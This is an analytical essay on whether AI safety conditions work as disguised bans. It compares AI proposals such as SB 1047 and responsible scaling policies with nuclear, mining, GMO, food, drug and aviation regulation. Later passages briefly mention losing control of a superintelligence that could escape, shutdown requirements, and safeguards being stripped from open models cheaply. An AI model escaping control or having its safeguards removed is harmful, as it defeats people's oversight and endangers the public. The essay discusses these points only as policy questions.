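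He also did not demand zero risk. He writes that "the risk cannot be eliminated", and he worries about people who can't accept this. As an example, he compares two policies. One has a 5% chance of avoiding all risk to humanity's existence and a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk. The other leaves a 20% risk for certain. The first policy's overall risk is 85.5%, which is far worse, but he feared that people would choose it because it seems to offer a way to avoid the danger entirely. He does describe a perfect Friendly AI that "creates zero risk", but he presents it as an exercise in imagining perfection before considering tradeoffs.

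In a blurb, Goertzel, then at Webmind, called the work "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Nine years later he attacked the institute for wanting to hold AI back.

This is strong evidence about 2001 but weaker evidence about later years, because people change their minds, and by 2023 Yudkowsky was publicly calling for AI development to be shut down. The simpler explanation is that he wanted a safe AI and came to think that nobody was close to building one, not that he had meant to stop AI all along. It would be odd for someone with that aim to start by designing an AI and arguing in print that nobody could prevent AI. The document doesn't rule out self-interest on the institute's part, though, since it argued against regulating AI and in favor of supporting the institute.

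### Uncompromising in public

A suspicious reader could more easily accuse Yampolskiy of using safety demands as a pretext. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he writes that safety researchers "have to be non-compromising in their position" to move the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public treats as respectable. Out of context, this sounds like advice to ask for more than you want.

In context, the remark doesn't hide a ban, since the next two sentences suggest considering a temporary moratorium on AGI research, though not on AI in general, and explain that it would give safety work time to get ahead. The remark is about persuasion, and someone can refuse to compromise on a thing they believe. It justifies a little caution, though, because when a person takes firm positions partly to shift a debate, readers can't easily tell what that person would settle for in private.

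The main problem with Yampolskiy's proposal is that no developer could meet its standard. Developers would have to show that their AI will be safe however capable it is, whatever it learns, wherever people use it and for however long. He compares this to showing that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, which he says has long been known to be impractical. He thinks the best we can hope for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". Yet the same paper proposes a "Safe AI Inside" government label and an "FDA for algorithms", which make sense only if some products pass. He also calls the moratorium temporary without saying what would end it. It would be reasonable to conclude that he hasn't worked out how these ideas fit together, which is a fault in the proposal and not a sign of bad faith. He even discloses that he would benefit from not being exterminated and from the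 field of AI safety flourishing.

In the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues that frontier AI development should halt because perfect safety is impossible. Drawing on Yampolskiy's work, Hunt argues that any method of controlling superintelligence will work only with some probability. Hunt considers an imperfect method inadequate because a superintelligence will find and exploit any hole, however small. Hunt therefore calls for an immediate worldwide pause "while we hold a collective debate on AI safety".

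That is an open call for a halt, so it can't be a pretext for one. The condition for ending the pause is strange, however, because if no method can ever be good enough, a debate won't produce one. Hunt doesn't say whether the pause would have to be permanent or the debate could end with people accepting imperfect safety, in which case imperfection alone was never a reason to stop.

When Hunt put the point to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, Leike replied that there is no "perfect" in the real world, only "good enough" and "not good enough". Asked what would happen if AI took off before anyone had strong solutions, he said, "You already know the answer to this question." Leike accepted that the danger was real and rejected only the demand for perfection, which seems right. But he also said that what counts as good enough "depends on how the technology develops", so a company can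 loosen the standard as easily as a critic can tighten it.

Yampolskiy was milder than the essay that relied on him. He told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to 2%, which is better than nothing. Hunt thought the change was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion. Both men think research could double the odds. Their disagreement comes from starting estimates that differ by a factor of ten billion, not from different standards of proof.

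### Accusations of capture

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the investor Marc Andreessen applies Yandle's categories to AI. He describes the Baptists as true believers who would pass a lie detector test, and the bootleggers as chief executives who stand to make more money if regulation protects them from startups and free, open-source software. He says the bootleggers usually win and gives the example of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. Its supporters promised to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the same banks were much larger by 2023.

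Andreessen also counts people who receive salaries or grants for warning about AI as probable bootleggers. That test is too broad, because almost everyone who studies a danger full time is paid to do so. It would also discredit Andreessen, whose own firm invests in technology companies.

Andreessen concedes that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", so he also addresses the argument itself. He asks what observation would show that the fear of AI killing everyone is wrong, and says the reply is mostly "You can't prove it won't happen!" That is a fair complaint about people who demand certainty. But he doesn't ask what would show his own predictions to be wrong, which include an infinitely compassionate tutor for every child and far fewer deaths in war. In notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen describes AI as compassionate and patient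 when discussing its benefits, but as mere code that wants nothing when discussing its dangers. This looks like selective rigor, though there is no reason to think Andreessen doubts what he says.

In the best-known accusation against a single company, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

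A week later Anthropic's chief executive gave a longer reply. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, made three points that bear on capture:

- Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.
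- Tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.
- The company would rather have one federal standard than a patchwork of state laws.

The exemption is the best of these points. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, so the rule it supported applied to Anthropic itself and spared small competitors. London's weavers did nothing like that. The point about customers is weaker, because it covers startups that buy Anthropic's models but not those that want to train rival ones. Sacks could also reply that a rich company can handle paperwork more easily than a rival that has only just passed $500 million in revenue, and that he was complaining about state regulation in general, not one bill.

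Even if Sacks was right, regulatory capture of this kind wouldn't halt AI development. The law Amodei describes requires companies to publish documents, but they can continue their work without proving anything first. The result would be an industry with fewer companies and more paperwork.

Reid Hoffman, a partner at the investment firm Greylock, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". He has said that Greylock has invested in Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Everyone in this dispute had money or influence at stake, so it is hard to settle by looking at who stood to gain.

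### Safety as an excuse to continue

People who want a halt make the reverse accusation, that companies fund safety research and adopt standards they can easily meet so they can keep building dangerous systems while looking responsible. Hunt's essay comes close to this accusation when it says that efforts at "safer AI" amount to enabling irresponsible development, but that claim is about effects and could be true even of people with the best intentions.

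The signs of a pretext carry over with small changes.

| Ask someone who says AI must wait | Ask someone who says AI can continue |
|---|---|
| Would you let work go ahead if the developer met the standard? | Would you stop work if the developer missed it? |
| What finding would end the halt? | What finding would start one? |
| Are you helping anyone to meet the standard? | Are you paying people to look for evidence that the system is unsafe? |
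| Do you ask as much of other dangers this large? | Would you accept evidence this thin from a nuclear plant? |
| Did the standard go up because someone was about to meet it? | Did it go down because someone was about to miss it? |

The bluntest accusation of insincerity came from Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for stopping AGI, on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. They were attacking responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous, and to pause if it has to. They wrote that companies were using these policies to "safety-wash scaling". They also said that many people in AI safety privately thought a saner world would stop all progress toward AGI, but publicly backed the policies because a halt seemed politically hopeless. Leahy and Gabe called this lying for personal gain. They said it also hurt their campaign, since people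 had often told them that most of the safety community disagreed with them.

One reader answered that it isn't dishonest to back your second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might actually pass, as long as they don't lie about preferring $20. Another asked whether most people at the organizations in question believed that AGI progress should stop. If they didn't, the accusation would misrepresent honest disagreement as secret dishonesty. This is a serious problem for Leahy and Gabe, whose main evidence is private conversations with people they mostly don't name. They challenged anyone who agreed with them to say so in public, but a person who stays silent may be hiding the belief or may not hold it.

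A more sympathetic reader cited evidence that others could check, from a US Senate hearing that May. A senator said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman responded by talking about jobs. When the psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which is milder than extinction. This suggests that Altman was playing down the danger in front of lawmakers, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI's safety work was for show.

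The same reader made a stronger point about incentives. Anthropic had just accepted a promise of $4 billion from Amazon, and under its scaling policy, Anthropic itself decides when a model has become dangerous enough to need stricter protection. That gives it a strong reason to find that its latest model falls just short of the threshold. This would be a problem even if Anthropic wrote the policy in complete sincerity.

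The companies and their allies reply that there is a sensible position between stopping and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe quote the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that helped develop the policies, calling them a "pragmatic middle ground". Leahy and Gabe also complain that Amodei used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. But that is what he should argue if he believes careful scaling is reasonably safe.

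The debate has since turned to how much delay a company will accept. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes Amodei's promise that Anthropic won't use each new frontier model for research on improving future models until 14 days after training it. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models will take us past the point of no return, and calls that assumption optimistic. On that assumption, the six pauses would total 84 days, so the plan would postpone disaster by less than three months.

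Häggström quotes Amodei calling the 14-day waiting period a "first small step" and an experiment. Amodei would like a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers, with a public agency able to extend it. According to Häggström, Amodei won't adopt the longer period without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

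Häggström, though angry, says the promise is far too small, not that it is fake. A company that cared only about its reputation could make the same promise as one that was truly worried but afraid of losing the lead, so the promise is very weak evidence of which kind of company Anthropic is. A promise is stronger evidence of sincerity when keeping it requires more sacrifice than an insincere company would accept. The institute's decision to do no practical AGI work, which Goertzel reported in 2010, was better evidence by that standard, although an organization with no product to sell gives up less.

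People who want to continue developing AI can also exploit demands for rigor. Yampolskiy compares AI developers with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who warns against abusing burden-of-proof requirements "for private gain" and says that by the time anyone has proved that superintelligence would be catastrophic, it could be too late. Refusing any restriction until the danger is certain sets a standard as hard to meet as the one Goertzel complained about.

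### When motives matter

Proving that somebody demanded AI safety in bad faith doesn't show that the systems are safe. If the newspapers found out about the council member's brother, the agent might still poison the water. She argued that the developer hadn't shown the agent to be safe, and her family ties don't affect whether that is true. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in 1983, when it declined to look for California's true motive in halting new nuclear plants. Likewise, a company's greed doesn't make its safety research wrong.

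Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something. Outsiders can check a published proof no matter who wrote it, but without access to the model and the records, they can't check a company's statement that it looked hard for dangerous behavior and found none. They can't check a campaigner's report of what executives say in private, either.

Motives matter most with promises about the future, especially those that leave more to somebody's judgment. OpenAI's promise to withhold scaling until it regains "enough confidence" depends on what its leaders want, and a moratorium that ended when a panel felt confident would depend on what the panel's members wanted. If a halt instead ends when an outside laboratory confirms a stated failure rate, the motives of the people in charge matter much less, though those people could still try to change the rule.

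A sincere promise to lift a halt may not be enough to end it. Yandle thought full-scale deregulation would rarely happen, because a rule survives when the people who believe in it and the people who profit from it vote together. A campaigner might honestly intend to end a moratorium once somebody meets the standard, but by then companies selling older AI systems might want to keep it because they profit from it.

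## Safety conditions that worked as bans in other fields

Legislators have attached strict safety conditions to other technologies for decades. Some of these conditions went unmet for so long that they worked as bans, while companies routinely meet others that look just as strict on paper.

### Nuclear power in California

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants. The halt lasts until the state's Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The commission must then report its finding to the legislature, which can overrule it. Disposal must be permanent, so the pools where plants keep their spent fuel don't count. LegalFix's text of *Section 25524.2* exempts four reactors, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre.

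Fifty years later, the condition is still unmet. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that the federal government has yet to find a permanent place for spent fuel. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, but the Obama administration dropped the plan after long opposition from the state. Finland has dug a deep repository for its spent fuel, so the American obstacle looks more political than technical. Even a California utility with the safest reactor design in the world would have to wait for the federal government to resolve its dispute with Nevada.

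Legislators passed the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would also have barred new plants until a permanent disposal method existed. The proposition's stated reason was harm to the land and people of California. Voters rejected it in June 1976. An Assembly committee said the waste problem was "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". It argued that if plants ran out of storage space, they might have to shut down, or the cost of dealing with the waste might soar.

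California's economic reason for its moratorium on new nuclear plants mattered because federal law leaves nuclear safety to the federal government. Two utilities sued, and in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would be invalid. The Court accepted California's economic reason and upheld the law. It declined to look for the state's "true motive", partly because legislators may support the same bill for different reasons. It also thought the search would be pointless, since a state could stop new plants on economic grounds anyway.

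The usual accusation about AI is that safety is the pretext, but in California the pretext, if there was one, was economics, because the state could not lawfully give safety as its reason. The utilities pointed out that approval of any disposal method would end the halt, however much the method cost, which is inconsistent with a law meant to address costs. The Supreme Court replied that nobody could estimate the cost until the federal government had picked a method. That is a fair answer, but legislators competing with Proposition 15 were probably not thinking only of electricity bills. Two justices would have let the state halt construction openly for safety reasons.

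Federal regulators also lacked evidence that nuclear waste could be disposed of permanently, but they kept licensing reactors. In 1977 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop until it had determined that permanent disposal was possible. The commission refused, citing progress toward a repository and the availability of temporary storage. It was far too hopeful about the repository, but plants have stored spent fuel on site ever since.

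It is hard to find one of Yandle's bootleggers here. The owners of the four exempt reactors gained protection from new nuclear competitors, but two of those owners brought the lawsuit. The halt did block new plants at first, since a trial court found in 1980 that the utilities would revive their plans to build them if the law were struck down. Its effect today is less certain. Ralph Cavanagh, who worked on the state's side of the 1983 case, says in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no utility in the state has had "the slightest interest" in building more, given the cost.

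The halt may now end without anyone meeting the condition. In August 2026 the legislature passed a bill to study new reactors, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September. According to Penn, lawmakers now worry much less about spent fuel and more about reaching their clean energy goals.

### "Prove it first" in Wisconsin

Copper, zinc and gold often occur in sulfide ore, where the metals are mixed with sulfur compounds. When miners expose this rock to air and water, it can produce acid that carries heavy metals into rivers and wells. The Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998) barred permits for sulfide mines unless the applicant could point to two mines in the United States or Canada, both in rock that could produce acid. One had to have operated for at least ten years without polluting water, and the other had to have been closed for at least ten years without doing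 so. A company that had settled a pollution case without admitting fault still failed the test.

The act's heading calls it a moratorium, but people on both sides disliked the word. Laura Gauger, who campaigned for the law, told Isthmus, a newspaper in Madison, that she preferred "prove it first". Al Gedicks, a sociologist who supported it, said it simply accepted the industry's claim that mining was safe and asked for an example. Tiffany, a sponsor of the law's repeal, also calls it a condition and "not a moratorium at all" in the column *How Wisconsin can help America make things again*. Other supporters were happy to call it a halt. Clean Wisconsin's *Mining Moratorium Act* describes a victory that "essentially put an end to" many types of metal mining.

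The evidence is mixed on whether the legislature wanted a ban. Some members had reason to expect that nobody would comply. In a 1995 report quoted in the Sierra Club's *History and background*, state staff had written that no metal mine could serve as a model for preventing acid drainage across the industry. But legislators repeatedly rejected amendments that would have made the law stricter by requiring example mines to have geology similar to the proposed site's. Legislators determined to ban mining would probably have voted for those amendments.

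The campaigners' aims are clearer. In January 1999 the Nicolet Minerals Company, which wanted to dig a zinc and copper mine near Crandon, submitted three example mines. Later that year, citizen groups asked the state's Natural Resources Board to require a single mine that passed both tests in an environment like Wisconsin's. According to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *1997 Act 171*, many of them said candidly that the law as passed did not clearly achieve its goal. The board unanimously refused. Asking for a higher standard just as a company tries to meet the existing one is suspicious, but these groups did so openly.

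The company might well have passed both tests. It offered the McLaughlin gold mine in California for the operating test, the Cullaton Lake gold mine in northern Canada for the closure test, and the Sacaton copper mine in Arizona for both. In 2002 the department rejected Sacaton because there was too little information about what had happened after it closed. But George Meyer, a former head of the department, told Isthmus that it was ready to accept all three mines when the company gave up in 2003. Since the department allowed separate mines for the two tests, McLaughlin and Cullaton Lake could have been enough, but nobody ever ruled on them. The Chippewa and Potawatomi tribes bought the Crandon site in 2003.

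Passing would not have proved much, though. Meyer, who had opposed the law, said one of the examples was in frozen tundra and another in a desert with no surface water. Thomas Evans, a state geologist, called the law "silly" because a clean record in Colorado wouldn't help Wisconsin regulate its own mine. He wanted companies to use the best current methods under close monitoring. A mine closed for ten years would have used even older technology, so regulators would have been judging methods that a new mine might not use. The rule gave companies much more reason to find a clean old mine than to design a cleaner new one.

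A clean record can also change after someone relies on it. Supporters of repeal pointed to Wisconsin's Flambeau copper mine, which ran from about 1993 to 1997, too short a time to meet the operating test. LexBlog notes that continued monitoring there found elevated copper.

Wisconsin's sulfide mining law probably had less effect than Bloomberg Law's *Wisconsin Repeals Decades-Old Sulfide-Ore Mining Ban* (2017) suggests when it says the law effectively halted sulfide mining for two decades. Before the law passed, *Is mining about dead in Wisconsin?* (Cobb, 1996) found only one active copper mine in the state, due to close within months, and strong opposition to opening others. An attempt to get permits for the proposed Crandon mine had already failed in the 1980s.

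Governor Scott Walker, who had voted for the law as a legislator, signed its repeal in December 2017. He said that technology had improved, according to WPR's *Gov. Walker Signs Bill Lifting Mining Moratorium*. The repeal also ended a requirement that mining companies maintain a trust fund in perpetuity to prevent and clean up pollution, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Nonferrous Metallic Mining*.

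The repeal did not bring a rush of new mines. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Recent and Potential Metallic Mining Projects in Wisconsin* lists exploration but no new mine. Kaeding (2026) reports in *Mining Company Wants to Drill 25 Holes in Wisconsin National Forest* that in November 2026, more than eight years after the repeal took effect, a company had preliminary federal approval to expand its exploratory drilling in a national forest. The safety condition may therefore not explain every mine that went unbuilt while it was in force.

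### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union had a working system for approving genetically modified crops in the 1990s. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing such products. Together they had enough votes to do so. Seven other governments said they would not authorize any product until someone demonstrated that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment, which, read literally, requires certainty.

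No EU law declared a halt to approvals of genetically modified crops, and companies could still apply. When the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, the EU denied that a moratorium existed. In 2006 a WTO panel concluded that a de facto moratorium had been in place from June 1999 until at least August 2003, and that it had caused "undue delay", which trade rules forbid. The panel found such delay in 24 of the 27 applications it examined. It did not decide whether the crops were safe, and it left the EU free to require approval before sale.

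The five governments clearly intended a halt, though they described it as temporary, with a definite end. The halt also benefited European maize growers by keeping out some American competitors. Seed companies couldn't satisfy the five governments with better data, because the governments wanted legislation. The EU passed that legislation in September 2003, and the following May the European Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet corn, though several governments still voted against it. The halt ended within about five years, largely because the EU's own lawmakers could meet its main condition.

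### Zero risk in food

In 1958 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from treating any food additive as safe if the additive caused cancer in people or animals. This rule, called the Delaney Clause after Congressman James Delaney, makes no exception for small doses or tiny risks. Congress applied a similar rule to food colorings in 1960.

The rule became harder to satisfy, though no one amended it, because chemists learned to detect smaller traces and laboratories fed animals more substances at very high doses. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the FDA had to ban Orange No. 17, one of two cosmetic dyes in the case, even though the agency estimated that it would cause cancer in at most one in 19 billion people over a lifetime of exposure. About five billion people were alive at the time, so the expected number of cases was less than one even if everyone was exposed.

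The Delaney clause also applied to some pesticide residues that became concentrated when manufacturers processed food, such as by boiling tomatoes down to paste. Regulators had approved many older pesticides before anyone tested them thoroughly for cancer risk, while new ones faced the zero-risk rule from the start. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences warned in 1987 that the clause could keep a safer new pesticide off the market and leave a more dangerous old one in use. This benefited the makers of the older products.

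The Environmental Protection Agency tried to exempt negligible risks, but a court ruled in 1992 that only Congress could do that. In 1996 Congress replaced the zero-risk rule for pesticide residues with "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result", and the House passed the change by 417 votes to none. Regulators have generally taken a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million to meet this standard. The new law was stricter in other ways, since it required regulators to add up a person's exposure from food, water and household use, and to give children extra protection.

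The original clause still governs additives and colorings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in candy, because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said that the hormonal process responsible doesn't occur in humans and that the evidence did not support claims that the dye in food endangers people, but the law required the ban anyway. Food companies have until January 2027 to comply. Many had already switched to other colorings, and a zero-risk rule is tolerable when such inexpensive substitutes exist.

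The Supreme Court took a different view of the word "safe" in 1980, in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration wanted to lower the workplace air limit from ten parts per million to one. It reasoned that because nobody had identified a safe level of a carcinogen, the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Court struck the rule down. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four justices that "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk-free", since people consider driving a car or breathing city air safe enough. He said the agency first had to show that the existing limit left a significant risk.

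As a guide, Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a significant risk, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. The agency could still set strict limits under the decision, and it adopted the limit of one part per million in 1987 after doing the analysis. But putting the burden of proof on the regulator also caused delay, and workers spent seven more years under the looser limit.

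### Drugs and aircraft

Before 1962, an American drug company had to give the FDA evidence that a new medicine was safe, and could sell it after a waiting period unless the agency objected. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries gave to pregnant women, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better data. Congress responded by requiring companies to get approval before selling a drug, and to prove through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that it works.

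The 1962 US law requiring drug makers to prove that their products work slowed the introduction of new drugs, though nobody intended it as a halt. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half, and argued that patients lost more from the delay than they gained from the law. Congress intended part of this fall, because it wanted to keep ineffective drugs off the market. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products approved under the old rules, it found about a thousand of them ineffective. Large companies also benefited from the law, because they could afford trials that small rivals could not.

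The law gave companies a strong reason to learn how to run trials. Trials typically start with a few dozen people and expand to hundreds, then thousands, and the FDA can stop them at any stage if the drug looks dangerous. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, yet the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024. So a regulator can reject most of what it sees without banning a technology, as long as companies can find out what evidence it requires and have a lawful way to collect it.

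American and European regulators expect each possible failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, a standard that sounds impossible to meet. They derived it from the accident rate. Airliners once had a serious accident about once in a million hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, so they divided one in 10 million by 100 to get one in a billion for each.

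The target was therefore meant to keep new aircraft at least as safe as those already flying. Engineers meet it by duplicating parts that might fail, and show this by calculating from the parts' failure rates. For software, regulators accept other evidence. Regulators also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can destroy the aircraft. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to comply, since passengers avoid planes that often crash.

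Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee safety. Regulators had approved Boeing's 737 MAX before two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software had pushed their noses down after a faulty reading from a single sensor, and Boeing's safety analysis had badly underestimated the danger. The United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The halt was expensive, but Boeing could end it by fixing the problem, and the planes flew again after Boeing changed the software and pilots got new training.

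### What separated the bans from the standards

Whether a safety condition worked as a ban depended less on how strict it was than on who could meet it and what they could do in the meantime. A limit of one failure in a billion hours is far more demanding than a requirement to show two mines with clean records, but the mining requirement was the one that worked as a ban.

| Rule | Who could meet the condition | What could continue | What happened |
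|---|---|---|---|
| California nuclear law | The federal government | Four exempt reactors | Still in force after 50 years |
| Wisconsin mining law | An applicant, by finding older mines elsewhere | Exploration | Legislature repealed it |
| EU crop halt | EU lawmakers | Applications and research | Lawmakers passed the new rules |
| Delaney Clause | Nobody, once a substance was found to cause cancer | Use of substitutes | Congress replaced it for pesticides |
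| Drug approval | The drug company | Human trials in stages | Companies comply routinely |
| Aircraft certification | The manufacturer | Test flights | Manufacturers comply routinely |

A drug company whose trial fails knows roughly what to try next, and a successful trial gives it a product to sell. A California utility had no comparable way to spend money on compliance. In Wisconsin, an applicant could at least look for old mines, but it had no control over how their former owners had run them. A safety condition doesn't encourage safety work if the applicant can't affect the result, even if the people who wrote it are sincere.

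Drug and aircraft regulators could also turn experience into new tests. The Delaney Clause left the FDA no such discretion, so the agency couldn't act on scientists' finding that a cancer in rats had no counterpart in people. An advantage of this rigidity is that companies can't lobby an agency to use discretion it doesn't have. But only a legislature can correct a mistake in the rule, and Congress took 38 years to correct the one about pesticides.

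### How well the comparison fits AI

Testing in stages suits an AI agent at a water plant rather well. Engineers could try the agent on a simulator, then let it advise human operators, and then give it control of one valve. If it failed, the harm would be local and other towns would learn from the failure.

The comparison with other industries fits superintelligence much less well, because the safety standards those industries meet all depend on surviving failures. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure came from a record of crashes, and Congress rewrote drug law after thalidomide had hurt thousands of children abroad. If people lost control of a superintelligence, they might not survive to change the law. AI regulators therefore have a better reason to require evidence beforehand than legislatures had in those fields. But they can't get that evidence in the usual way, because limiting a first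 trial to a few dozen people doesn't limit the harm if the system can escape.

Some of these harms would also be hard to reverse, since modified crops can spread their genes and nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. But they would mostly stay in one region. A place that bans a technology can also still use what others make with it. Wisconsin still buys copper, and California gets some of its electricity from a nuclear plant near Phoenix that its utilities partly own. A local ban on superintelligence would not protect the place that passed it, because a system built elsewhere could harm people everywhere.

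"Prove it first" would be the worst of these rules to copy for AI, because a developer of superintelligence could comply only by showing that someone else had already run one for ten years.

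## What AI laws and proposals have required

Opponents have said that several AI bills and open letters require the impossible. We can check this by looking at what each text requires a developer to show, who judges the evidence, what work can continue in the meantime, and what would end any halt.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024, and for months its opponents said that it required developers to prove the unprovable. The early text contains similar language. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the version of March 20, which covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or likely to perform as well as one. Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which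 meant it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if certain disasters would be significantly harder to cause without the model. These disasters included weapons that kill large numbers of people, cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, and equally costly crimes that the model commits on its own.

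Excluding a possibility is a lot to ask, even with "reasonably" in front of it. The bill also counted capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had retrained the model, so the developer had to consider what strangers might do to it later. It is hard to see how anyone could honestly have made this determination for a model at the frontier. But the bill offered another route to developers who couldn't make it:

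1. The developer protected the model against theft, built in a way to shut it down completely, and filed a written safety protocol with the state.
2. It could then train the model, unless there was still an "unreasonable risk" that someone, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause a disaster.
3. After training, it tested the model to find out whether it could now make the determination.
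4. If it still couldn't, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards against misuse, again unless an unreasonable risk remained. It then had to certify every year that it was complying.

The critics were right that the determination was nearly impossible to obtain, but they misjudged what would happen without it. Work without a determination required more safeguards and paperwork, and had to stop only if the risk was unreasonable.

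Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argues against the bill in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It says every developer of a covered model must affirm that the model has no hazardous capability, which means "certifying safety before they have even begun testing the model", but it leaves out the bill's other route to compliance. It calls the certification "an impossible task" and warns that failure could bring a perjury charge. It also quotes an example from Dean Ball, a policy researcher, in which an attacker trying to break into a city's wastewater plant writes all the malicious code himself but has a chatbot write a polished email in the name of the plant's IT director. Ball thought the chatbot's developer might face a perjury investigation, which he compared to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

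Under the March text, that email probably wouldn't have counted, because an attacker can get a well-written email without a frontier model. A developer that made a wrong determination in good faith was also still in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied in some other way.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) examined the critics' main claims, including that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers wrote in a letter that this was "virtually impossible". At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it specified "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings thinks the misreading probably helped to get that phrase removed. The final version instead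 required "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for centuries. Brookings expected the change to bring more legal certainty but less rigor about safety. If that is right, the false claim that the bill demanded certainty helped weaken its safety standard.

The legislature also dropped the penalty of perjury from SB 1047 and, at Anthropic's request, let the attorney general sue only when serious harm had happened or was imminent. Developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train still had to write a safety protocol, follow it, publish a redacted copy and hire outside auditors every year. But they didn't need permission to train or release a model, so the amended bill couldn't have blocked either in advance.

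Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, made a stronger criticism. She argued that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because developers can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A hidden ban would work this way, by setting a sensible-sounding condition that a whole class of products can never meet. An amendment in June exempted copies and modified versions outside the developer's control, but Brookings found the wording about the original model ambiguous until the final amendments fixed it. Even then, the bill could have discouraged developers from releasing models openly. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless.

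Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. A legislature could answer that objection by changing which models the bill covered, without changing the standard of proof.

### Two public letters

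In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers to humanity, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable.

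*Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that the proposal amounts to requiring "nearly perfect foresight", which people don't have. Its examples of failed forecasts include the hundreds of millions of famine deaths that forecasters expected in the 1970s and the 10 million driverless cars predicted to be on the roads by 2023. The article argues for trial and error instead, and cites with approval OpenAI's plan to release weaker systems first and learn from them.

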